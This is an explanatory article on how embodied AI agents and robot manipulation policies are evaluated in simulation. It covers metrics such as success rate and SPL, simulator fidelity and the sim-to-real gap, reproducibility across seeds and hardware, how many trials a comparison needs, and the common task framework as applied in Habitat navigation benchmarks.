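# Simulation as a method for evaluating embodied AI: reproducibility, common tasks and the roboticists' doubts

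## What it means to test an embodied agent in simulation

An embodied agent is a system that senses an environment and acts in it through a body. The body may be physical, as with a warehouse robot or a drone, or it may exist only inside a computer program. Researchers do much of their testing of these agents in simulators, programs that compute what a robot's cameras would show and how objects would move when the robot acts. Simulated trials cost little, run faster than real time and break nothing, but roboticists have long distrusted them because an agent that does well in a simulator may fail on the physical machine. The practical question is how much of a simulated result holds on a physical robot. A simulator might rank several agents correctly but give the wrong success rates for them, or it might get both wrong.

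### One trial, from start to score

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a can and a bowl on it, and someone tells it to put the can in the bowl. The arm's policy determines how it moves. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a trained neural network, that maps what the agent senses to its next action. For the arm, the input might be two camera images, the angles of its joints and the written instruction. The output might be a small displacement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. A large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions is called a vision-language-action model. The policy runs many times in a row, because each action changes the scene a little and the next one is computed from new camera images.

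One such run is a trial, or rollout. It begins from a starting state (where the can, the bowl and the arm are, what else is on the table, how the light falls) and ends in success, failure or a time-out. Success needs a precise definition, because the can might end up leaning on the rim, or the arm might shove the bowl halfway across the table on the way. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a project that trains manipulation policies in simulation, requires that the receptacle carry at least half of the object's weight and that it not have moved more than 10 cm or turned more than 45 degrees. In the cup-nesting task in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a cup does not count as released if the gripper has opened but still traps it.

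The success rate, the share of trials in which the agent completes the task, is the most common metric in the field, and researchers often report it badly. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticized papers for commonly giving the percentage with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the success criterion. Eight successes in ten trials with the can always in the same spot and eighty in a hundred with the can placed all over the table are very different results, but both are reported as 80%.

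When the agent has to travel, the success rate leaves out something important. A mobile robot sent to find the can in the kitchen might get there only after touring every bedroom. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeded and 0 if it did not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Four invented trials show the arithmetic:

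| Trial | Success | Shortest path | Path taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 6 m | 6 m | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 6 m | 8 m | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 5 m | 10 m | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 7 m | 7 m | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.25, and dividing by four gives an SPL of about 0.56, although the success rate is 0.75. The "max" in the formula caps each score at 1. Without it, a robot that stopped just short of the goal, but close enough to count as a success, could score above 1.

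Anderson and colleagues require the agent to signal that it has finished, so that it gets no credit for wandering past the goal by accident. They measure distance along the shortest route an agent could travel, so a robot on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close. By default, the agent must finish within two body widths of the goal, but other researchers set other limits. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow route instructions in ordinary language, gives 3 metres as typical and still treats SPL as a key measure.

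SPL has known faults. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, scores 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) pointed out that SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. It also noted that the same detour lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one, so SPL figures from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable.

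### What the simulator computes

A simulator keeps a full record of the scene, called its state, which includes the position and speed of each object and the angle of every joint. At each step of a trial, the renderer turns the state into camera images and the policy outputs an action based on them. The robot controller model converts that action into motor forces, the physics engine computes the next state, and the task scorer checks whether the success criterion holds. The renderer, controller model, physics engine and task scorer are all approximations.

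The physics engine approximates mechanics. Most engines treat objects and the links of the arm as perfectly rigid, so the can never dents and the arm never flexes. Contact is harder to approximate, because real materials deform under pressure and friction changes with speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how engines use simpler models instead, such as contact at single points or small springs with dampers. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, lets bodies sink slightly into one another because this keeps the equations well behaved. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, this does no harm in many tasks, but in a tight insertion a simulated part can slide into place where the real one would jam. The overlap probably doesn't matter when a can is dropped into a wide bowl. Somebody also has to supply the can's mass and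 friction, which are not always easy to measure.

The renderer approximates light and sensors. Simple renderers assume an ideal camera and leave out lens flare and the distortion a rolling shutter causes in moving objects, while better ones trace rays of light to produce photorealistic images. Depth cameras, which measure distance, are a particular problem with shiny objects such as a metal can, because real ones lose readings on shiny surfaces and simulators often omit such defects.

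The controller model simulates the electronics between the policy and the motors. Policies usually output a target position rather than commanding forces directly, and a control loop inside the arm drives the joints towards that target. Modellers commonly describe this loop by its stiffness (how hard it pulls towards the target) and its damping (how strongly it resists fast motion). Manufacturers often give outsiders no access to the real loop, so modellers have to infer these values. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did so by replaying recorded actions in the simulator and adjusting both values until the simulated gripper followed the real one's path.

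The task scorer reads the simulator's state directly, so it can check a rule like "half the weight on the bowl", which nobody could judge by eye at a real table. It can still credit an attempt that would fail in reality. *Physical AI* gives the example of an insertion that reaches the right depth in the simulator but would not hold in a real fixture. The monograph also lists the choice of starting states as a source of error. If the simulated can always stands upright in the middle of the table, the test does not cover cans lying on their side against the wall.

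Some newer systems replace the physics engine and the renderer with one neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. These learned video simulators, or world models, keep no explicit record of where objects are, so a scorer has to judge the robot's performance from the images alone.

### Training in simulation and testing in simulation

Researchers can train a policy in a simulator or on hardware, and they can test it in either setting. That gives four combinations, three of which involve simulation in quite different ways.

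Training and testing both in simulation is the cheapest arrangement. Many public benchmarks use it, as did the early experiments on *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), a platform for navigation in scanned buildings. If the simulator has a flaw, however, the policy can learn to exploit it and score better on the test as a result. *RoboLab* (2026) attributes two problems to this arrangement: policies overfit to a simulator's quirks, and benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing between good methods. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, is an example. The best recent models succeed there more than 98% of the time, which *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason to build something harder.

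Roboticists studying sim-to-real transfer train a policy in simulation and test it on a physical robot. A policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator gains nothing from it in the physical test, but testing this way takes robot time and carries some risk to the arm and to anyone near it. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on legged robots without further training, whereas manipulation typically needs some real data. It also describes the SplatSim experiments, in which arm policies trained only on simulated images succeeded in 86.25% of physical trials, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

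The reverse arrangement trains on recordings from real robots and tests in a simulator. It suits the builders of large vision-language-action models, who already have the recordings and want to avoid thousands of physical trials. Li and colleagues built their simulated environments, called SIMPLER, for this purpose. A policy trained this way has had no chance to learn the simulator's flaws, but it is also unfamiliar with the simulator. A policy that handles real cans well may fumble a rendered one because the image looks different from its training recordings, and so score too low. In an extreme case, Wilcox and colleagues ran policies trained on real recordings in their simulator without retraining, and the success rates were too low for a reliable ranking.

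Training and testing on physical robots needs no simulator, and the results are the reference for judging all other approaches. Many groups train on both simulated and real data, so the boundaries between approaches are not always sharp.

An error in the training simulator makes the policy worse, while an error in the testing simulator gives people a wrong idea of how well the policy works. Training and testing can even call for different simulators. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues that *Physical AI* describes, policies trained in a set of loose variations on a real scene succeeded 90% of the time in the scene itself, while policies trained in one faithful replica succeeded 25% of the time. But anyone who wants to know how a robot arm will perform in that particular room has to test it with that room's layout, lighting and friction. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues,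 2019) explicitly limits its question to testing and takes no position on whether to train in simulation.

### Comparing methods and forecasting performance

People also run simulated tests for different reasons. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) distinguishes between benchmarks that compare learning algorithms trained on a fixed dataset and simulations meant to estimate how a policy will perform on a real robot.

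MESA is a recent example of a comparison under equal conditions. Wilcox and colleagues gave every method the same 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 single-arm tasks and tested each from the same fixed set of starting states. Two of the methods share an architecture and differ mainly in that one, a vision-language-action model called π0, had already trained on a large robot dataset. On the single-arm tests π0 averaged 31.7% and its counterpart 22.8%. On the two-arm version, which had its own shared training set, the advantage disappeared (29.6% against 30.4%). Such a comparison can be informative even if the simulator is imperfect, because both methods face the same errors. If the simulated can is a little too light, it is too light for both, although this might still favour whichever method grips more loosely. Wilcox and colleagues also say that their rankings depend on the training data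 and protocol they supplied.

A forecast predicts how often one particular trained policy will succeed on a real robot, for example at putting a can in a bowl. Like the comparison, it requires fixed rules and enough trials, but it also requires evidence that results in the simulator predict results on the real robot. More simulated trials cannot provide this, because they only measure more precisely what happens in the simulator. The evidence has to come from paired trials, in which researchers run the same policy on matching setups in simulation and in reality, preferably with several policies, because a match for one policy could be luck.

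The simulator's error can go in either direction. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overstated the performance of every one. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes every time on the robot succeeded only 34% of the time in the simulator, so no standard discount would correct both errors. Physical trials are also expensive enough that studies tend to run few of them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a large study by current standards, used 20 simulated trials but only 5 physical ones for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. Five trials can only measure success rates in steps of 20 percentage points, so finer estimates require pooling. *Physical AI* also warns that agreement measured on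 one set of policies and conditions needs rechecking whenever either changes.

### Fidelity, the sim-to-real gap and predictivity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the look and physics of the world. One can measure it without a policy, either by comparing a photograph of the can with its rendered image or by sending identical commands to the real and simulated arms and comparing their motions.

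The sim-to-real gap covers only those differences between simulator and world that change how a policy behaves. If a simulated can has the wrong label, fidelity is lower, but there is no gap for a policy that ignores labels. Slightly wrong friction might create a gap if the can slips. Aljalbout and colleagues make a related distinction between the "reality gap", the difference between the two environments, and the "performance gap", the difference in one policy's results. They add that nobody can replicate the world exactly and that successful transfer does not require it.

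Predictivity is how well results in a simulator forecast results on physical robots. Kadian and colleagues argued that researchers should judge simulators primarily by predictivity rather than by visual or physical realism. Realism may well help, but it does not guarantee predictivity. When *A Practical Recipe* compared three established simulators on the same five policies, the simulators ranked the policies differently.

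A simulator can also predict one thing well and another badly. Take three policies for the can and the bowl, with invented success rates:

| Policy | Physical robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 45% |

Simulator A's success rates are off by 30 points for every policy, but it ranks the policies correctly. Simulator B is off by only about 10 points on average, yet it ranks the wrong policy first. A is therefore more useful for choosing which policy to install, while B gives a better estimate of how often the can will miss the bowl.

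## Reproducibility: what simulated trials control and what they do not

Simulators A and B give different results for the three policies, but repeating the test in either one would probably give the same result as before. People call this reproducibility, and it is one of the main arguments for testing in simulation. However, the word has several meanings, and simulated tests are not reproducible in every sense.

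*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the computing society ACM, defines a result as repeatable if a researcher can reliably get it again, reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original code and data, and replicable if an independent group can get it with materials of its own making. In the example of the can and the bowl, the result is repeatable if a lab reruns a trial and the can lands in the same place. It is reproducible if a lab in another city downloads the simulator and the policy and finds the same success rate, and replicable if a lab with a different simulator, or a real table, also finds that policy 1 beats policy 2. Simulation makes repeating a trial easy and reproducing a result fairly easy, but it gives no special help with replication, because somebody still has to build the new setup.

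ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), and Drummond's *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009) uses the terms in the opposite way from ACM's current definitions. Drummond argues that a result is best supported by an experiment that differs from the original. For example, when Rømer inferred in the 1670s from the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io that light has a finite speed, many astronomers preferred other explanations. Bradley persuaded most of them in 1729 with a different observation, a shift in the apparent positions of stars. Drummond considers exact copying the weakest kind of confirmation, useful at best for catching fraud. That is too harsh for robot testing, where restarting from exactly the same state also makes it easier to compare two policies.

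### The case for simulated trials, premise by premise

Savva and colleagues gave the standard argument in 2019 when they introduced Habitat. They were writing mainly about training, but the argument carries over to testing:

1. Physical trials are slow.
2. They are costly.
3. They can damage the robot, its surroundings or people.
4. Nobody can reset a physical scene to exactly the same state.
5. Nobody can copy a physical setup exactly into another laboratory.
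6. Simulated trials have none of these problems.

Much of the slowness of physical trials comes from the people involved. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thorough evaluation of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour. The AutoEval system uses one trained model to judge success and another to put the objects back. It runs 500 physical trials in 24 hours and needs human help about three times. The simulator Habitat, by comparison, could render more than 10,000 frames per second on one graphics processor.

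Simulation is also cheaper, with some qualifications. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a platform for testing policies in simulation and on physical robots, gives each policy 180 physical trials and identifies the cost of physical rather than simulated trials as what now limits progress. But somebody has to build the simulated scene, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate well enough to be useful. The policy also has to compute its actions in either setting. Savva and colleagues noted that many popular networks ran 10 to 100 times slower than their renderer, so a fast simulator can spend most of a trial waiting for the policy.

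The premise that simulation is safer holds up best. Zhou and colleagues had to confine their arm to a safe zone and restart its motors after collisions, whereas a simulated crash does no physical damage. But unless the success criterion forbids collisions, a policy can slam into the table on its way to the can and still be scored as a success.

Physical trials are harder to reset exactly than simulated ones. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes two shirt-folding policies tested from the same five starting arrangements. Both always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth, so a policy that was tested by chance on the easy arrangements would have looked much better than its rival. The team later reorganized the lab and retested one policy from four of these arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the change and failed all 8 after it. If its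 success rate had stayed the same, a difference that large would occur about once in 500 tries. A simulator can put every object and lamp back exactly, but it cannot determine exactly where the real shirt lay. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) allows for this by running 20 simulated trials from points in a 2 cm square around each real starting position and averaging the results.

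Copying a physical setup between laboratories is difficult because policies react to lighting and camera angle, so two labs with the same robot and objects can still get different results, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A simulator can be downloaded, but the labs also need to share the benchmark's rules. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) explains that RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, first runs a scripted demonstration from each starting state and scores the policy only on the states where the script succeeds. If a small change in one lab's physics makes the script fail on a new state, the two labs are scoring policies on different sets of states.

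### How many trials a comparison needs

If the can lands in the bowl in 14 of 20 trials, the measured success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. A policy with a true rate of 46% would succeed 14 or more times in only about 2.5% of such 20-trial tests, and one with a true rate of 88% would succeed 14 or fewer times about as rarely.

Comparing two policies takes many more trials. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

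n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test reports a difference between equally good policies, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance that the test detects a difference that exists, at 80%. For a 70% policy and a 60% one, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, and n is about 353. (A slightly different formula gives the 356 that *Physical AI* quotes.) At six minutes a trial, including the reset, that is about 35 robot hours per policy and 70 for the pair. Zhou and colleagues' automated system would need about 17 hours per policy. For a difference of five points, 65% against 60%, n rises to roughly 1,470. A simulator running 100 copies of the trial in parallel at real-time speed would finish 353 trials in 24 minutes.

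Simulated tests can still have too few trials. *RoboLab* runs ten per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute ran 50 physical trials and 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and condition. Near 50%, the uncertainty is about 14 points for the physical trials and 7 for the simulated ones.

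Exact resets reduce the number of trials needed, because both policies can face identical starting states. Only the states where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If d is the share of such states, the formula for a ten-point difference becomes n = 7.85 × (d − 0.01) / 0.01. When the two policies' outcomes are unrelated, d is 0.46 and n is 353 as before. If one policy alone succeeds in 15% of the states and the other alone in 5%, d is 0.20 and about 149 pairs are enough. Researchers can match physical starting states too, though less exactly. They can also reduce the number of trials by scoring partial progress and stopping once they have enough evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a case where this cut the number from 80 to 18.

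A simulator can produce many trials that carry little information. If the policy, the starting state and all the random choices are the same, repeating a trial adds no information. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, ran a simulated block-stacking test 288 times per policy, but from only 24 starting states, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals do not account for the repetition. The survey adds that the relevant sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects.

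### Bryson and colleagues on robots and simulations

*Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, a paper by Bryson, Lowe and Stein for a NIST workshop in August 2000, is an early defence of simulation shaped by the need for many trials. They argued that the behaviour of complex agents varies too much for a few demonstrations to be conclusive, and that researchers should borrow the methods psychologists use on people and animals. These include analysis of variance, which checks whether the differences between systems are large compared with the variation among each system's own runs. They also include testing design changes in every combination, because a change may help only when another is present. Such experiments need many trials that other laboratories can repeat, which is expensive on robots. Yet a well-known view in the field held that good experiments required robots.

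Bryson and colleagues discussed three arguments for that view. The first is that simulations never contain the full complexity of the world, so their designers decide in advance what the problem is. The second is that a simulation that did contain it would cost more to build than a robot. The third is that researchers who write their own simulations can fool themselves or others, whereas a robot's achievements are plain to see.

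They replied that robots are simplified too. A simulator of Khepera, a small robot popular for experiments with many trials, gave nearly the same results as the robot itself, partly because the robot had become simpler. They concluded that either the simulator was a valid research tool or the robot was not. If a whole community built a simulator without a particular theory in mind, doing so would spread the cost and leave less room for bias. They thought simulation guarded better against self-deception because other laboratories can repeat a simulated experiment exactly.

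Letting others rerun a simulator guards against a researcher who misreports results or tunes them in private. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the designer picked an easy problem, because everyone who reruns the simulator inherits the designer's choices. The RoboCup soccer simulator, the advocates' own showcase, could not model a goalkeeper kicking the ball over opponents. Instead, it let a keeper holding the ball jump instantly to any point in the goal box, and every laboratory worked with this same physically impossible behavior.

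They concluded that robots are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for evidence about complex agent intelligence. This claim about agents in general is reasonable for comparing ways of building them, but it does not help predict how often a particular arm will drop the can.

### Seeds, versions and hardware

Programs draw their random choices from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so fixing the seed fixes the choices. In tests of *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the Gazebo simulator, five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies. With different seeds, the final scores varied by about 7%. The identical runs show that the software works as intended, but only runs with different seeds indicate how well the training method does in general.

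The variation can be much larger. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, four times on the same 50 demonstrations and tested each version on a physical arm. The four versions succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials. Repeating one version's trials perfectly in a simulator would not show how the other three perform. Even the Toyota team's large study computes uncertainty for individual trained policies and leaves out the randomness of training.

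Changing the computer can change the result too. Jiang and colleagues kept the policy, seed, starting state and code fixed and moved tests to a different processor. On LIBERO, the simulator's internal state diverged in all ten tasks they compared, and in five the camera images and the robot's actions diverged as well. In one task involving a bowl, the states differed slightly from the first step, the images from step 54 and the actions from step 58. By step 88, the task was recorded as complete on one machine but not the other. The policy responds to the camera images, so a small difference during a grasp can grow. Reruns on the same machine were identical, and on another benchmark, CALVIN, none of 50 compared sequences diverged when only the main processor changed.

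For this reason Jiang and colleagues ask that an independent run follow the documented protocol and give a score compatible with the uncertainty of a finite number of trials, not that runs be identical across machines. They also want authors to publish per-trial outcomes and a long list of settings, including software and driver versions, since any of these might explain a discrepancy. *Physical AI* makes the related point that changing how often the controller acts changes the system under test. Overall scores can vary less than the results of single trials. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and physical tasks, found consistent scores for three policies across three GPUs of the same model, which is an easier test than switching to different hardware.

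Simulators that run thousands of trials at once on a GPU can give different results from identical starting conditions. Computers round numbers, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and parallel hardware does not always add in the same order. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in seven simulators. A steel ball rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and the test compares the cubes' positions five seconds into the run. The team built the same scene physically and ran it 16 times. In each simulator they ran 16 copies at once, with identical starting conditions and fixed seeds, and repeated this ten times. The distances below are averages per cube, after matching the cubes of one outcome to those of the other as closely as possible.

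| Simulator | Distance from the real outcome | Difference between parallel copies | Difference between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.52 cm | 4.76 cm | 0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.38 cm | 0 | 1.39 cm |
| MJX | 3.97 cm | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.23 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Genesis | 4.78 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 5.40 cm | 4.21 cm | 0 |
| Madrona | 211.60 cm | 32.53 cm | 11.47 cm |

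Only MJX and Genesis were reproducible in both respects. ManiSkill came closest to the real cubes even though its copies gave different results. That variation may have helped, since real collisions also vary and a simulator with 16 identical copies predicts only one pattern. The test used one scene on one GPU, and Zhang and colleagues warn that other hardware, drivers or simulator versions could change the figures.

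### Engines that disagree about the same contact

The table also shows that the simulators gave different results for a collision, even though they all received the same measured masses and friction. Madrona is an outlier because its cubes barely slowed down on the wooden surface. But ManiSkill and Isaac Lab use the same physics engine, PhysX, and one was still twice as far from reality as the other, so using the same engine evidently does not guarantee the same result.

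Some of the disagreement comes from how engines represent contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes three approaches. Drake treats touching bodies as slightly springy and computes the force from how far they overlap. MuJoCo solves a simplified version of rigid contact, which is fast but can produce unphysical effects when objects slip. Bullet is designed to model rigid contact with ordinary friction, but its solver may reach its step limit before it finishes, and a spring-like correction then keeps the bodies apart.

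Older comparisons found no engine that was best at everything. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) summarizes several, including a test of seven engines in which Bullet did best overall but not on every task. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019) describes a 2015 study by Erez and colleagues in which MuJoCo did best on robotics problems and gaming engines did best on gaming problems. Erez was one of MuJoCo's creators, but the study did not declare an overall winner.

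The disagreement between engines matters less for some tasks. *UniLab* (2026) trained policies to imitate human movements in one engine and ran them in another without retraining. The average error in joint position changed by at most 3 mm for a dance, about 5 mm for a shuttle run and 19 mm for a wall flip. A policy that constantly corrects the robot's posture can probably compensate for small differences in the physics, which a wooden cube hit by a ball cannot do.

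### Reproducible and valid

A reproducible result can still be wrong. In all ten runs, MJX put the cubes 3.97 cm from where they really landed, with no variation to the third decimal place. Anyone who runs the same version on the same hardware should get the same error.

The Toyota team found a less obvious case in a task that required turning a mug the right way up. Every policy did better on the physical robot than in the simulator. People decided when to end the physical trials, while the simulator stopped each trial at a fixed time, even if the robot was about to finish. When the team cut the physical recordings off at the same limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. Rerunning the simulated test, even with 20,000 trials instead of 200, would have given the low score again because the time limit was part of the test. The team noticed the problem because they had also run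 the task on a real robot.

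## The common task framework applied to embodied behaviour

A simulated test that any laboratory can rerun does little good if each laboratory runs a different one. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation faced this problem decades ago, and dealt with it by agreeing on one test and handing the marking to an outsider. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, calls this arrangement the common task framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. By his definition it has three parts:

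1. a publicly available training dataset, in which each example comes with a list of measurements and a class label;
2. enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from the training data a rule that predicts the label;
3. a referee, who runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports the score objectively and automatically.

His best-known example is the Netflix Challenge, in which teams predicted users' film choices and the winners received $1 million.

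### Charles Wayne's programme

Donoho follows Liberman's account of the framework's origins. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation, judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit", and in effect ended its funding for decades. Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, restarted funding for language research in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. For machine translation, DARPA set the task, and the standards agency NIST produced the hidden test data and scored the results.

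Neither side liked the common task framework at first. The buyers in the Defense Department objected, "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." The researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

The common task framework worked anyway, and Church and Hestness report Liberman's reasons. Funders could start a project without fear of being fooled, and could keep paying for it because they saw the error rates fall. Researchers who had resented two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, since automatic scoring took almost no effort. Groups without DARPA money joined to be part of the exchange. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the arrangement began as insurance against fraud, but its most important effects may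 have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication between researchers.

Donoho reports that Liberman also noticed that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data, and that most of the gain comes from many small improvements. At 10% a year, for instance, an error rate of 20% would drop to 18% after one year and to about 7% after ten.

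Donoho goes further and says that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. This is probably an accurate description, but it does not show that the framework caused the success. Tasks with clear right answers are easier both to score and to learn, so the framework may have spread first to problems that machine learning would have solved without it.

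### Demonstrations, benchmarks and competitions

A demonstration, such as a video of an arm putting a can in a bowl, shows that the robot did the task at least once. Corke, Dayoub and colleagues complain in *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) that much robotics research stops at "my robot worked". They want roboticists to report the percentage by which one algorithm beats another on a stated measure.

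A benchmark fixes the task and the scoring but does not require a referee. For example, a lab can download LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and publish its own score. Nothing stops the lab from trying twenty versions of its policy on the test tasks and publishing the best score.

A competition has rules, rivals and a prize in money or fame, but it does not need shared training data or hidden test cases. In a robot football tournament, for example, each team can prepare as it likes, and its result depends partly on the opponent it draws.

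The common task framework combines a benchmark's fixed scoring with competition, and adds a test hidden from competitors. Corke and colleagues think competition is essential, arguing that datasets without it have little effect on a field. They say this has happened to most robotics datasets, perhaps because there are too many for any one to become widely used. Their model is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly contest from 2010.

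### A test that reacts to the agent

ImageNet's organizers could hand out test photographs and collect the answers, because a program's guess about one photograph does not change the next. A robot's camera images depend on its earlier actions, such as whether it turned toward the kitchen or the hall. Savva and colleagues, whose stated long-term aim for Habitat was a common task framework for embodied agents, therefore concluded that competitors must upload code rather than predictions.

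| Part of the framework | Predicting labels | Embodied agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Labelled examples | Scenes to practise in, with starting points and goals |
| Competitors | Submit a prediction rule | Submit a policy as runnable code |
| Hidden test | Unseen examples | Unseen scenes that respond to each action |
| Referee | Compares predictions with labels | Runs the trials in a simulator and scores them |

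Corke's group ran the Robotic Vision Challenge on video from simulated robots moving through indoor scenes, and entrants had to find the objects in hidden sequences. This works for evaluating perception, but it could not measure behaviour because entrants did not control the camera.

When a test responds to the agent's actions, the organizers have to specify many details that don't arise in a contest using photographs. Savva and colleagues found this when they took up PointGoal navigation, which Anderson and colleagues had defined in 2018. An agent starts at a random place in a building it has never seen and must reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west, without a map. Papers had filled in the remaining details differently or had not reported them, so their scores were hard to compare.

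One gap was how to specify the goal. Some researchers gave its coordinates once, at the start, and others updated them after every step, which amounts to telling the agent its exact position. Savva and colleagues decided that the task should give the goal once and that any help with position should count as a sensor. Their own agents had such a sensor, a perfect GPS and compass, but it was now an explicit part of the setup.

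| Rule | Habitat's setting in 2019 | Why it affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Body and camera | Cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m high; 90-degree view | A wider body does not fit through every gap |
| Actions | Forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees, stop | Some earlier agents jumped 1–2 m between fixed points |
| Collisions | A blocked move covers part of the distance or none | On some earlier grids, collisions could not happen |
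| Stopping | Agent must signal within 0.2 m of the goal, in at most 500 actions | A looser limit would turn some failures into successes |
| Routes | 1–30 m, with most nearly straight ones removed | Straight routes need no real navigation |

Limiting the share of nearly straight routes made a large difference. In scenes from Gibson, a collection of scanned buildings, 37% of randomly drawn routes were nearly straight. Savva and colleagues cut the share to 10% and found that all the metrics looked inflated without this filter. Two teams could therefore have used the same buildings, agent and formula and still have published scores that were not comparable, because they had chosen their routes differently.

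### Learned navigation against classical mapping

With the rules fixed, Savva and colleagues revisited a comparison of classical and learned navigation that two earlier papers had made. Classical methods, known as SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), estimate the agent's position, build a map and plan a route on it. Learned methods train a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal. Mishkin and colleagues had trained their networks for about 5 million steps and found that the classical method performed better.

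Savva and colleagues trained for 75 million steps. At 5 million steps, they also found the classical method ahead. A learned agent with a depth camera caught up after about 10 million steps in the Gibson buildings and about 30 million in Matterport3D, a collection with larger scenes. At the end of training, its SPL in the test scenes was 0.79 against 0.51 for the classical agent on Gibson, and 0.54 against 0.39 on Matterport3D. The earlier finding therefore held for the amount of training used, but not in general.

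The reversal has limits too. Savva and colleagues compared one representative of each family and explicitly drew no conclusion about which is inherently better. The agents also moved without error and always knew their position. A learned agent with no camera reached the goal in 62% of the Gibson trials, apparently by following walls, and one with a colour camera did so in 64%, so much of the score evidently came from the perfect position sensor. Depth agents trained in the smaller Gibson buildings did better on Matterport3D (0.68) than those trained on Matterport3D itself (0.54), probably because easier routes gave them more early successes to learn from.

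Rendering speed determined whether this experiment was feasible. Each run needed 75 million frames. Earlier simulators of realistic interiors typically rendered tens to hundreds of frames per second, and at 100 per second a run would take almost nine days. Habitat rendered about 1,800 colour-and-depth frames per second at the resolution used, which reduced the time to under 12 hours. The experiment needed 30 runs to cover five random seeds, two collections of buildings and three kinds of camera input. At 100 frames per second, these would have taken about 260 days to render. A physical robot taking one action per second would need well over two years for a single run.

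### The Habitat challenges, 2019 to 2023

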